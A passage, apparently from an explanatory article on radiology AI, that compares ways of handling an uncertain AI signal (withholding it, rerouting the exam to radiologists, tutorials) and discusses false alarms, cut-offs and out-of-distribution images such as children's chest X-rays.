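| Withholding | Reader, who doesn't see it | Reader may catch the error | Reader loses a right answer | Cohen and colleagues tested the model, not readers |
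| Rerouting | Radiologists without the AI | Nobody catches the error | Radiologists spend time on an exam the AI could have decided | Simulation for uncertainty, prospective trials for risk |
| Tutorial or feedback | Reader | Depends on what the reader has learnt | No signal for individual cases | 20 physicians understood the AI better; 8 radiologists did not become significantly more accurate |

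The options differ most in what happens when the signal is wrong. With rerouting, a false alarm leads only to a reading that would have taken place anyway, so a hospital can set a cautious cut-off and accept many false alarms. An alert with the same cut-off would appear on most cases and soon become meaningless. In the Dutch simulation, the AI was classed as uncertain on 62% of exams, a rate that is workable for sorting mammograms but far too high for a warning box.

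Withholding the AI's answer is easiest to justify when the image is of the wrong type, since a pneumonia model's answer about a hand is worthless. On a child's chest X-ray, an alert lets the reader decide whether to rely on the AI, and she may know whether she reads such images better than it does. But she can use the alert this way only if someone has told her how accurate the AI is on children, which the tutorial should cover.
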